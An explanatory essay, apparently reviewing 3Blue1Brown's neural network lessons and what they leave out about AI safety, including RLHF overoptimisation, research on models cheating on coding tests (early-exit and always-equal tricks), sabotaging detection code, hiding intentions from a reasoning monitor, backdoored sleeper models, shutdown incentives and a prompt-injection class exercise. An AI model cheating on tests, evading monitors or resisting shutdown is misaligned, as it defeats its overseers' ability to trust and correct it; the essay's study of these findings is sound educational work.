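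The one line of code is a good choice for predicting text, but it contains no term for truth or helpfulness. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same misconception, a model lowers its loss by predicting that misconception.

The unmade lesson on scaling laws could have built directly on these ideas. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula for their loss, which is what researchers call the average cross-entropy:

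$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text and the loss is in nats per token. The 1.69 is an estimate of the entropy of the text, the part that no model could predict. The other two terms are the KL divergence that remains because the model is too small or was trained on too little text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, these terms are about 0.06 and 0.25. Doubling the text would have lowered the loss by about 0.04, and doubling the parameters by only about 0.01. Other researchers later revised the constants, but their values also imply that GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size.

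### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Researchers often convert cross-entropy into perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy in bits. In the example with three letters, the right model has a perplexity of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8, and the wrong one $2^{1.75}$, or about 3.4. A model with a perplexity of 3 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely options. A model that gave every token in GPT-3's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257.

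Four months after Sanderson's video, on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use this measure to compare their models and set common safety standards. They would agree on limits and promise not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8. Stanciuc calls these perplexity scores, but a perplexity can't be lower than 1. The figures are its logarithm, the cross-entropy.

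Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure as their "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Comparing companies by this number is hard because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the score depends on the data and on how a company splits text into tokens. If two models both need one bit per character, but one uses tokens of four characters and the other tokens of five, their cross-entropies are four and five bits per token. Dividing by the number of characters would correct for the difference in tokens, but the scores would still depend on the data, and each company chooses the text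 it measures its models on.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a lead author on the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous, raised the more serious objection that perplexity measures only pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's supporting figures, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

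| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, and their abilities differ because of what OpenAI did after pre-training. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. Capping loss might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic would rather combine a score for the finished model with tests of whether it can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

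A cap on perplexity could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did for the best open models overall (margin of error 35 to 75 per cent). If the same were true at the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would be, particularly since a cap would make companies put more effort into everything else.

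The compression videos prepare viewers well for the first half of this dispute. Viewers would need to know how a model changes after pre-training to follow the second half, and the series barely covers that.

### How human feedback trains a model

In the short introduction, Sanderson and Sun call RLHF "just as important" as pre-training but give it only three sentences. Their account of workers correcting the model is fair for an eight-minute lesson, though it leaves out the reward model, a second network that is trained on the workers' feedback and then used to train the chatbot. Much of what can go wrong with RLHF happens in the reward model.

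GPT-3, whose parameters Sanderson counted one matrix at a time, would have been a good example. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to turn it into an assistant called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for it to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine of its answers to the same request from best to worst, and a ranking of nine gave 36 pairwise comparisons. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

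Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than 40 people can give, so the developers train a reward model to imitate the people. It takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, $r$. For two answers A and B, it predicts the probability that a person would prefer A as

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid from chapter 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the cross-entropy of these predictions. If the person did choose A, the cost is 0.45 bits, and if the person chose B, it is 1.9 bits. A viewer of the series already knows every part of this step.

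Next, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones people compared, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\text{objective} = \text{average reward} - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

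Here $\pi_0$ is the set of probabilities that the original model gave to each possible answer, $\pi$ is the new set, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the same quantity as the extra quarter of a bit above. It measures how far the chatbot has drifted from the original model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

The objective has an exact solution. The best probabilities for an answer $y$ are proportional to

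$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

This is the softmax formula again, weighted by the original probabilities and with $\lambda$ in place of the temperature. A high $\lambda$ leaves the model almost unchanged, while a low one puts nearly all the probability on whatever the reward model scores highest.

### When a higher score makes the model worse

Suppose a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan, and only three answers are possible. An accurate answer points out the flaws, a flattering one praises the plan, and a rude one insults the user. The original model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The people who compared such answers liked praise, so the reward model scores the answers 1, 2 and 0. Scores that matched what the developers want would be 1, 0 and −1.

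| Penalty λ | Accurate | Flattering | Rude | Average reward | Average true value | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.76 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.96 | 0.04 | 1.21 |

As the penalty weakens, the average reward rises in every row. The true value rises at first because the reward model correctly scores rude answers lower, and removing them improves the model. It falls once the rude answers are nearly gone, because the model can then gain more reward only by replacing accurate answers with flattering ones. A developer who saw only the reward would think the last row was the best. The flattering version of GPT-4o from April 2025 was a mistake of this kind.

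In this calculation, the harm comes from optimising hard against a measure that is only approximately right, and it doesn't require the model to have any intentions, bad or otherwise. The reward model ranks most pairs of answers as the developers would, and the training follows the formula exactly. An animation could easily show the problem with two curves that rise together and then diverge.

In real training nobody can draw the second curve, because nobody has a formula for what people want. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton got around this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and treating its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's comparisons of answers, then optimised a language model against the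 smaller ones. Because the large model could score any answer, they could track the true reward throughout the optimisation.

The true reward rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the true reward well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, in nats. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much the reward model gets right and $\beta$ how quickly its mistakes catch up. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

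$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, chosen for illustration, the true reward peaks at about 1.36, when $d = e \approx 2.7$. At $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$ the true reward is back to zero, so the model is no better than before the training. At $d = 9$ it is about −0.89. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to $d \approx 4.5$ and raises it to about 1.79. In the experiments, reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the decline.

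The same thing happened with a method that doesn't train the language model but has it write $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this procedure is only $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for a thousand answers. Here the true reward followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which also rises and then falls. Any method that selects for a high score also selects for answers whose score is too high, so the decline isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

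Gao and colleagues also tried the penalty for drift. In their setup it worked much like stopping the training early and didn't give a better true reward for the same amount of drift. The large reward model that stood in for the truth had itself learned from human comparisons, so the experiment covers only part of the problem. It measures how a copy of human judgement fails under optimisation, but it can't measure the gap between what people approve of and what is good for them, as in the business plan example. The formula was fitted to the data, and it can't be right very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

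### Models that learn to cheat

Companies now also use a lot of reinforcement learning that doesn't rely on human opinion. For example, a model writes a program, the computer runs a set of tests, and the model gets a reward if the program passes. Flattery can't affect the test results, but the tests are still only a stand-in for what the developers want, which is a working program, and a model can pass them without writing one.

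In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks. They started with a pre-trained model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in its instructions. Then they trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning that they knew allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program early with the signal that normally means success. Another was to return an object that counts as equal to everything, so that any comparison with the right answer succeeds.

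The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. They hadn't trained it to do anything else wrong, but at the same point in training its behaviour got worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When they simply asked the model about its goals, about half of its responses contained private reasoning about hiding a harmful aim behind a harmless answer. When they asked it to help write software to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

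RLHF only partly fixed this. After further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in that setting but remained misaligned in tasks where it acted on its own. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. Similarly, the 2017 digit network's high test score did not reveal its failure on noise.

A much simpler remedy worked better. The researchers changed the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They think the model had learned from its pre-training text that cheating goes together with other bad behaviour. In the short introduction, Sanderson and Sun ask readers to picture a chatbot as a machine that completes a film script about a person and an AI assistant. If training rewards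 the assistant for cheating, the script most plausibly continues with the assistant cheating in other ways too. But if the script allows cheating, an assistant that cheats is only following the rules.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. The researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable and gave the model the idea of exploiting them. A model in normal training would have to find ways to exploit its tasks itself.

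In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that had learned during training to make tests pass without solving the tasks. It often wrote in its reasoning that it was about to do this. A weaker model, used as a monitor, caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it read the reasoning, compared with 60 per cent when it saw only the actions and final output. The researchers then tried to stop the cheating by adding the monitor's verdict to the reward, so that suspicious reasoning lowered the score. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its intention to do so, because training had exploited the monitor's mistakes as it had those in the tests.

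## What the lessons say about danger

Nothing like these experiments appears in the lessons of 2017 and 2024. The words "danger", "harm", "misuse" and "deception" don't occur in the official texts of those lessons on 3Blue1Brown's website. Other words familiar from AI safety have different meanings there. In chapter 6, "alignment" means how closely a key and a query point in the same direction. The risks mentioned are stepping too far downhill, overfitting, and getting lost among billions of numbers. Sanderson and Pullen use "control" when explaining that we can change the weights and biases directly but not the activations. "Safe" occurs once, where Sanderson and Sun tell readers it is safe to think of each column of an attention pattern as a set of weights.

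A word search can miss passages that discuss danger in other words, so the table gives whatever in each lesson comes closest to discussing harm, misuse, control or the difficulty of understanding a model. It leaves out the 2026 compression videos.

| Lesson | Date | Minutes | Closest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1, *But what is a neural network?* | Oct 2017 | 19 | A network may work for reasons nobody expected, so it is worth looking inside |
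| Chapter 2, *Gradient descent* | Oct 2017 | 21 | Machine learning is less like science fiction than like calculus |
| *Analyzing our neural network* | Oct 2017 | text only | The trained network confidently reads noise as a 5 |
| Chapter 3, *What is backpropagation really doing?* | Nov 2017 | 14 | None |
| Chapter 4, *Backpropagation calculus* | Nov 2017 | 10 | None; it ends by admiring "genuinely incredible technology" |
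| Chapter 5, *Transformers* | Apr 2024 | 27 | Engineers don't set the parameters, only the procedure that tunes them |
| Chapter 6, *Attention* | Apr 2024 | 26 | What attention heads really do is "much harder to parse" than the example |
| Chapter 7, *How might LLMs store facts* | Aug 2024 | 23 | Superposition may explain why models are "especially hard to interpret" |
| *Large Language Models explained briefly* | Nov 2024 | 8 | Workers flag "problematic" output; behaviour is "an emergent phenomenon" |

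Wellesley College's *Introduction to Neural Nets* lists the lengths of the first two videos, and AICI's *Attention in transformers, visually explained* lists the length of chapter 6. The eight videos total about two and a half hours.

Nearly all of these passages are about understanding models, not about harm. The short introduction doesn't define "problematic" output, a term that could cover anything from rudeness to instructions for a weapon. The only remark about a company restricting its model is an aside in the chapter 5 video, which the written lesson omits. In the transcript of Sanderson and Sun's lesson, Sanderson explains that OpenAI caps the temperature so that people don't see its tool producing nonsense, which is a concern about embarrassment.

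### Why the models are hard to understand

The 2024 lessons return to this difficulty several times but don't always explain it the same way. In the short introduction, Sanderson and Sun attribute it to the way behaviour emerges from training.

Researchers who study large models often use "emergent" in a stronger sense, for an ability that small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. Jason Wei and colleagues listed many such abilities in 2022. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that much of the suddenness comes from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its score goes from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent, which looks like a jump. The stronger sense matters more for safety, because developers would get little warning of a dangerous ability that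 arrived suddenly. Sanderson and Sun don't say whether abilities appear suddenly.

Chapter 7 suggests superposition as the reason. The written lesson introduces it as an idea known to interpretability researchers, while Sanderson calls it a hypothesis in the video, according to the transcript of Sanderson and Sun's lesson.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Enough patient work, perhaps by other AI systems, would solve the problem if it were only one of size, but if the problem is superposition, researchers first need a tool that separates the features. Neither the work nor the tool would help much where training has found a solution with no short description, which is roughly what the DeepMind team concluded about the athletes and their sports.

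Chapter 1 has the series' only practical argument for looking inside a network. On 3Blue1Brown's page for that lesson, Sanderson says he doesn't like to treat networks as "a total black box". Someone with a feel for the weights has a place to start when a network fails. When it works, "but not for the reasons you might expect", studying the weights can correct wrong assumptions. Safety researchers make a very similar argument to this second one, but they want to find out whether a model that behaves well in tests will keep doing so, while Sanderson wants to design better networks.

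### The links under chapter 7

The chapter 7 video's description links to the DeepMind team's AI Alignment Forum posts about athletes and to two papers from Anthropic, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). It also lists resources from Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, whose conversation with Sanderson inspired the lesson's layout. These resources include an annotated reading list, a beginner's guide, a demonstration of sparse autoencoders, and coding exercises from ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for alignment research.

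Most of this material comes from people who study models because they worry about them. The Alignment Forum is for research on keeping very powerful AI systems aligned with human values. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic researchers write that they would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought a complete list of a model's features might help, because researchers could then check what the model can represent. Superposition makes such a list hard to compile, because features don't correspond to single neurons and nobody knows how many there are.

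*Towards Monosemanticity* was a first attempt to list a model's features. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. Anthropic hoped that the method would eventually let people monitor and steer models from the inside. A one-layer model is far too simple to deceive anyone, so the paper could only test the method. In May 2024, three months before chapter 7, the company applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and reported features related to deception, flattery and dangerous content. A model would need a feature for deception even to follow a novel about a liar, and Anthropic cautioned that having one doesn't mean that a model deceives.

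None of this is in the lesson. Sanderson presents the storage of facts as naturally interesting, and says he didn't know the fact about high dimensions until he studied transformers. He values superposition because it might explain, among other things, why models improve so much with size. In the written version, Sanderson and Sun describe sparse autoencoders as a tool for extracting a model's "true features" and call Anthropic's posts "really great". They don't say why anyone would want the features, or that the DeepMind posts appeared on a forum about alignment. A viewer who follows the links will quickly find both out, but one who only watches the video could take interpretability for pure science.

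Studying what happens inside a model can be pure science, but there is also a safety argument for it. Two models might give the same answers in every test, one because it does what its developers want and the other because it has learned to behave well when someone is testing it. Comparing their answers can't tell them apart, but looking at what happens inside them might.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting the known errors of reward models, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its parameters or training data, failed. This is encouraging, although the successful teams could also search the training data, so their success wasn't due to interpretability alone.

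Nanda has become more cautious about interpretability. In a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, he argued that it won't reliably find deceptive AI. Current tools miss too much, so failing to find a sign of deception is weak evidence that there is none. He still thinks the work is worthwhile as one safeguard among several. Viewers who followed his reading list in 2024 may have formed higher hopes than he now has.

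### What viewers could work out for themselves

The lessons show that nobody wrote GPT-3's behaviour by hand, so if it does something bad, nobody can fix it by deleting a line of code. Reading its 175 billion parameters at one per second would take about 5,500 years, and the reader still wouldn't know what most of them do.

The viewer could then ask whether testing might replace understanding. GPT-3 has 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 2,048 at a time, so the number of possible inputs of full length is

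$$50{,}257^{2{,}048} \approx 10^{9{,}628}$$

Nobody can test more than a tiny sample of these. If $n$ randomly chosen tests find no failure, the failure rate $p$ could still be as high as the value at which such luck has a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After a million tests without a failure, a developer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below three in a million. That would still allow up to about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The digit network did well on its test images, but it confidently classified random noise as a digit.

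Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 0, because $e^z$ is positive for every score $z$. Training can therefore make a bad answer extremely unlikely, but it can't rule one out. A separate program can block individual tokens, for instance by removing all but the 20 most probable, as Sanderson did for his demonstration of high temperatures. But a harmful answer can consist entirely of ordinary tokens.

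Chapter 5 also contains nearly everything needed to show a harm that researchers had already measured. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues took word vectors trained on news articles and compared the names of occupations with the difference between "she" and "he", a gender direction much like Sanderson's step from "man" to "woman". "Nurse" and "receptionist" were far towards the female end, and "captain" and "philosopher" towards the male end. A program that used such vectors to sort job applications could favour men for some jobs without anybody intending it. Sanderson does the same kind of test with plurals, so testing occupations would have taken him perhaps a minute. The lessons use "bias" only for the number that a neuron adds to its weighted sum and for the tendency of random vectors to be nearly perpendicular. Sanderson and Sun present the gender direction simply as advantageous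 for the model.

On 3Blue1Brown's page for chapter 2, Sanderson remarks that machine learning is more like calculus than a "crazy sci-fi premise". That describes training well, but it doesn't mean that the trained system can do only simple or harmless things. Natural selection is also a simple process, and it produced complex animals. Viewers could still draw that mistaken conclusion, and the lessons do little to prevent it. Sanderson doesn't draw it himself, but people often dismiss concerns about AI in similar terms, saying that a language model only predicts the next word.

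### What the mechanism doesn't reveal

The lessons are least helpful on goals, partly because they so freely describe networks as wanting things. Chapter 2 describes the cost as a measure of "how bad the computer should feel". Chapter 3 describes the neuron for the digit 2 as wanting its activation to go up, and the algorithm as adding that neuron's desires to those of the other nine. Nobody would take this literally, and it makes backpropagation easier to remember. But when chapter 6 describes the weights as doing whatever helps the model "accomplish its goal of predicting the next token", the passage doesn't make clear whether this is also a figure of speech.

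Training rewards prediction, but the trained model needn't have prediction as an aim, and it may behave as though it had quite different aims. In 2024, Adam Karvonen described a small language model he had trained on nothing but written records of chess games. The cost function rewarded only correct prediction of the next character, not winning. The model still learned to play reasonable chess, because most players try to win, and their moves are hard to predict without taking that into account. So training on prediction can produce goal-directed behaviour. The lessons offer no way to find out whether any such goal stays the same from one conversation to the next.

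Deception is even harder to foresee from the mechanism, because a viewer of the series could follow every calculation inside a deceptive model and have no reason to suspect it. In January 2024, three months before chapter 5, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere described models that they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, most clearly in the largest models. In one version, training against bad behaviour taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A million tests with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong, but the resulting bound of three in a million would not have applied to prompts that gave 2024. The researchers trained the behaviour in on purpose, so the experiment shows that it can survive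 safety training but doesn't show that ordinary training creates it.

The lessons also describe a model that only writes. In the short introduction, it completes a film script, and the worst it could do is write a bad line. An agent uses the same loop of predicting, sampling and adding to the text, but when the model writes a command, such as one to open a file or send an email, another program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there. This takes very little new mathematics, but it means that a mistake in the text can lead to a deleted database or a payment to the wrong person. After Chapter 5, viewers need only one more idea to understand agents, but someone who pictures a script would probably not think of it on their own.

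The argument about loss of control depends on both agents and goals. In an early version from 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid being switched off. For example, suppose a system earns one point for every day it runs, and people switch it off each day with probability $p$. Its expected total is about $1/p$, so reducing $p$ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises the total from about 100 points to about 1,000, whatever the points are for. Training that rewarded the total would therefore favour behaviour that made a shutdown less likely.

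This conclusion depends on several assumptions that the mathematics in the lessons can't establish. The training has to reward results over a long period, and the system has to be able to affect whether people switch it off. These conditions don't hold for a chatbot whose training scores one answer at a time. They are more plausible for an agent that works on a task for days and has access to the computers it runs on, but the lessons don't cover such a system.

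## Use in university courses and a museum

Some people watch the lessons for a course, where a teacher can add what Sanderson leaves out. Public teaching material from seven places, five in the United States and one each in Britain and Germany, gives some idea of how often teachers do so. The sample is small and not random, since it includes only people who posted material that mentions 3Blue1Brown, and they may plan their teaching more thoroughly than most.

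### Who assigns which lesson

In spring 2026, Calvin University in Michigan used two lessons from the series in CS 376, a computer science course that covers language models. At the Colorado School of Mines, Wu Fung and Ivanitskiy put the series at the top of the reading list for a mathematics course on GPT models. *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a set of course notes from Loyola Marymount University, says it's always a good idea to start with a 3Blue1Brown video if there is one on the topic. Illinois Wesleyan University has a list of resources with a teacher's comments. Durham University's *Generative AI* is general guidance rather than course material. MIT AI Alignment's *Week 0* prepares people for a reading group on AI safety run by MIT students.

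| Source | Lessons | Status | Safety or ethics in the same material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvin University | Short introduction, chapter 6 | Introduction recommended, chapter 6 set before class | Ethics, flattery, agent failures, reward hacking, scheming |
| Wu Fung and Ivanitskiy | Whole series | Required | Interpretability, alignment, safety and policy |
| MIT AI Alignment | Chapters 1 to 6 | Optional preparation | The whole programme |
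| Loyola Marymount University | Any on the topic | Recommended as a first step | Bias, false claims, copyright; no section on alignment |
| Illinois Wesleyan University | Short introduction, chapter 5 | Recommended | No item mainly about safety |
| Durham University | Short introduction | Recommended | None on the same page |

In the German example, a slide in *Exploratory Data Analysis with R and Python*, apparently from Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences, recommends the whole playlist as background. A data analysis course is unlikely to include a session on alignment. None of the teachers lists a video to show in class, so students presumably watch the videos on their own.

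### From attention to reward hacking in sixteen days

Calvin's schedule moved quickly from how the models work to their risks. In the first week, students had the short introduction on their reading list and began discussing how chatbots flatter their users. They were to watch the attention lesson by 8 April. On 24 April the class turned to training with rewards, and one of that week's questions was how to prevent reward hacking, such as the cheating on programming tasks that Anthropic studied. Sanderson's planned lesson on human feedback could have covered the same material.

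In between, the class worked with agents. In one exercise, a model that could run commands had to summarise a file containing hidden malicious instructions, and students watched it leak fake passwords. In another, they asked it to clean up, a harmless-sounding request that might lead it to wreck the system it was running on. Someone who knows only the film script in the short introduction would hardly expect either result. The readings also included tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, of whether models scheme, that is, secretly pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

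Calvin's teacher also explained what the people who fine-tune a model do, which the short introduction does not specify, and added that their role will probably change as developers rely more on computer-generated feedback.

The course at Mines goes further into alignment. Wu Fung and Ivanitskiy begin their syllabus by pointing out that nobody understands how large language models do what they do, and that many researchers see risks ranging from unemployment to "existential risks due to misaligned AI systems". Students need multivariable calculus, linear algebra and some data science or machine learning to enrol, but still have to watch the series. The group project, worth 40 per cent of the grade, must be about alignment or interpretability.

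The reading list includes *Risks from Learned Optimization* by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which covers a question blurred by the lessons' use of the word "goal" for models. A system trained towards one objective may learn to pursue another that gave the same results during training. For example, if the exit of every training maze is green, a system rewarded for reaching the exit could learn to head for green things. It would get a perfect score until a maze had a green object somewhere other than the exit.

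Both courses cover much of what the videos leave out. However, the Mines course is weak evidence about classrooms in general, because its teachers set out to teach alignment and chose the series to introduce it.

### Where the gap stays open

Loyola Marymount's notes, current to November 2026, fill part of the gap. They explain that word vectors encode meaning, then include a question for students about whose meanings are encoded and direct them to reading on bias. Chapter 5 covers word vectors and the gender direction but not this question.

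The notes also explain why models make things up so confidently. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance would. Training a model to do well on such a test therefore teaches it to guess. This is a small alignment problem, although the notes present it as a shortcoming of language models and leave the details of later training to another course. They have no section on systems that people might be unable to control.

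On the Illinois Wesleyan list, the teacher recommends the short introduction for its new ideas about training and chapter 5 as a foundation for the two videos after it. The other items are mostly about architecture. The one closest to safety is Karpathy's hour-long introduction to language models, whose last part covers jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and hidden instructions like those in Calvin's exercise. Durham's page describes Sanderson's introduction as "beautifully illustrated" and links to Sun's text version, but adds nothing about risk.

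Students at these universities may well hear about safety in another class. But a recommendation on a list leaves them in much the same position as anyone else who finds the video on YouTube. Most viewers aren't taking a course, since a thousand courses with 50 students each would account for less than 1 per cent of the short introduction's views.

### Courses that start from the risk

People who teach AI safety use the series too. The organisers at MIT AI Alignment want newcomers to be able to explain roughly how training works and what a transformer consists of, and they consider chapters 1 to 6 "fully sufficient" for that. The six videos take about two hours. Participants need no background in AI, and the organisers expect most to be able to skip the week.

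After covering the mechanism, MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) moves from forecasts of AI progress to two weeks on alignment, followed by threat models, ways of controlling AI systems, interpretability, governance and careers. The first alignment week covers outer alignment, which means that the reward captures what the developers want. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was a failure of outer alignment. The second week covers inner alignment, which means that the system has learned to pursue what the reward was meant to encourage. In the example with the green exits, the system learned to pursue something else.

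Both questions require little more than chapter 2's idea of a cost function that training reduces. Someone who has never heard of queries and keys can follow them, which may be why the organisers include only two hours on how the models work, and make them optional. If they are right, chapter 2, released in 2017, is enough preparation for an introduction to alignment.

The mechanism becomes more useful in the week on interpretability. Participants learn about tools that trace how a model arrives at an answer, and MIT AI Alignment expects them to be able to argue both for and against relying on such tools to detect deception. The last reading is Neel Nanda's sceptical post on the subject. The six chapters that participants watch don't include Chapter 7, the only one about what researchers find inside language models.

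### The museum behind the short introduction

Sanderson made the short introductory video for an exhibit that covers many of the subjects the video omits. The Computer History Museum (2024) in Mountain View, California, opened *Chatbots Decoded: Exploring AI* on 20 November 2024, the day the video came out. The exhibit occupies 2,000 square feet and is for visitors of high-school age and older. Visitors can try ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, talk to a humanoid robot called Ameca and see more than 30 objects from the history of talking machines.

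The Computer History Museum says its exhibit *Chatbots Decoded* will help with "both the hopes and fears" around the technology. Chief curator Kirsten Tashev told The Almanac that the museum wanted to bridge the gap between the people who make AI and those who use it. Sanderson's animation covers the makers' side. The users' side includes a deepfake video and questions about whether AI will take away jobs or human contact, according to San José Spotlight.

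In the online version, the Computer History Museum describes facial recognition systems that often misidentify people of colour, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting hateful messages within 16 hours of joining Twitter. Other parts cover artificial companions, chatbots as therapists, copyright, electricity use and regulation. Just before the animation, visitors read about the dispute over whether language models understand anything or only repeat patterns.

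The museum's exhibit also gives much more detail about the workers whom Sanderson and Sun mention in passing. Visitors learn that millions of people, many in developing countries and some in European prisons, label images and text for AI systems, often for low pay and for up to 12 hours a day. Some of them help stop chatbots from producing inappropriate output.

Nearly all of these concerns are about what people do with AI or what companies do to build it. The exhibit's text comes closest to describing a system beyond human control when it mentions HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns murderous until an astronaut disconnects it. The museum includes HAL as a famous depiction of a talking machine and doesn't discuss whether real systems could resist being switched off. So even a visitor who read every panel would learn a lot about the harms of chatbots but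 little about alignment. Most viewers of the short introduction have never been to the museum and see the video without this context.

### How much viewers learn

In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that runs GPT-2 in a web browser and lets people type in their own text, change the temperature and watch the probabilities shift. The version the researchers presented in April 2026 includes an experiment comparing the tool with Sanderson's transformer videos and a written guide by Jay Alammar.

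The researchers recruited people online who were interested in how AI generates text but knew little about it, and randomly assigned each to the tool, the videos or the guide. They cut material on other subjects, such as image generation, so that each version took about 30 minutes, and gave participants up to 45. They excluded 38 of the 128 participants, mostly for failing checks on attention and effort, which left 30 in each group. The participants then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz without looking back at the material. The questions covered, for example, why a transformer uses several attention heads and what an MLP adds after attention.

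The tool group answered 73.3 per cent of the questions correctly, or just over five out of seven. The video group scored significantly lower (p = 0.021), and about the same as the group that read the guide. Judging by the group sizes and the p-value, the gap was probably 10 to 15 percentage points, or about one question. The video group did particularly badly on the overall structure of a transformer, the main subject of chapter 5.

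Yet the video group rated its understanding about as highly as the tool group did. One viewer who chose the second-highest rating admitted forgetting most of the details by the time of the quiz. Cho and colleagues suspect an illusion of understanding, in which a clear story makes people feel they have learned more than they can recall. Viewers who overrate their grasp of how the models work may also be too confident about what dangers the models can and can't lead to.

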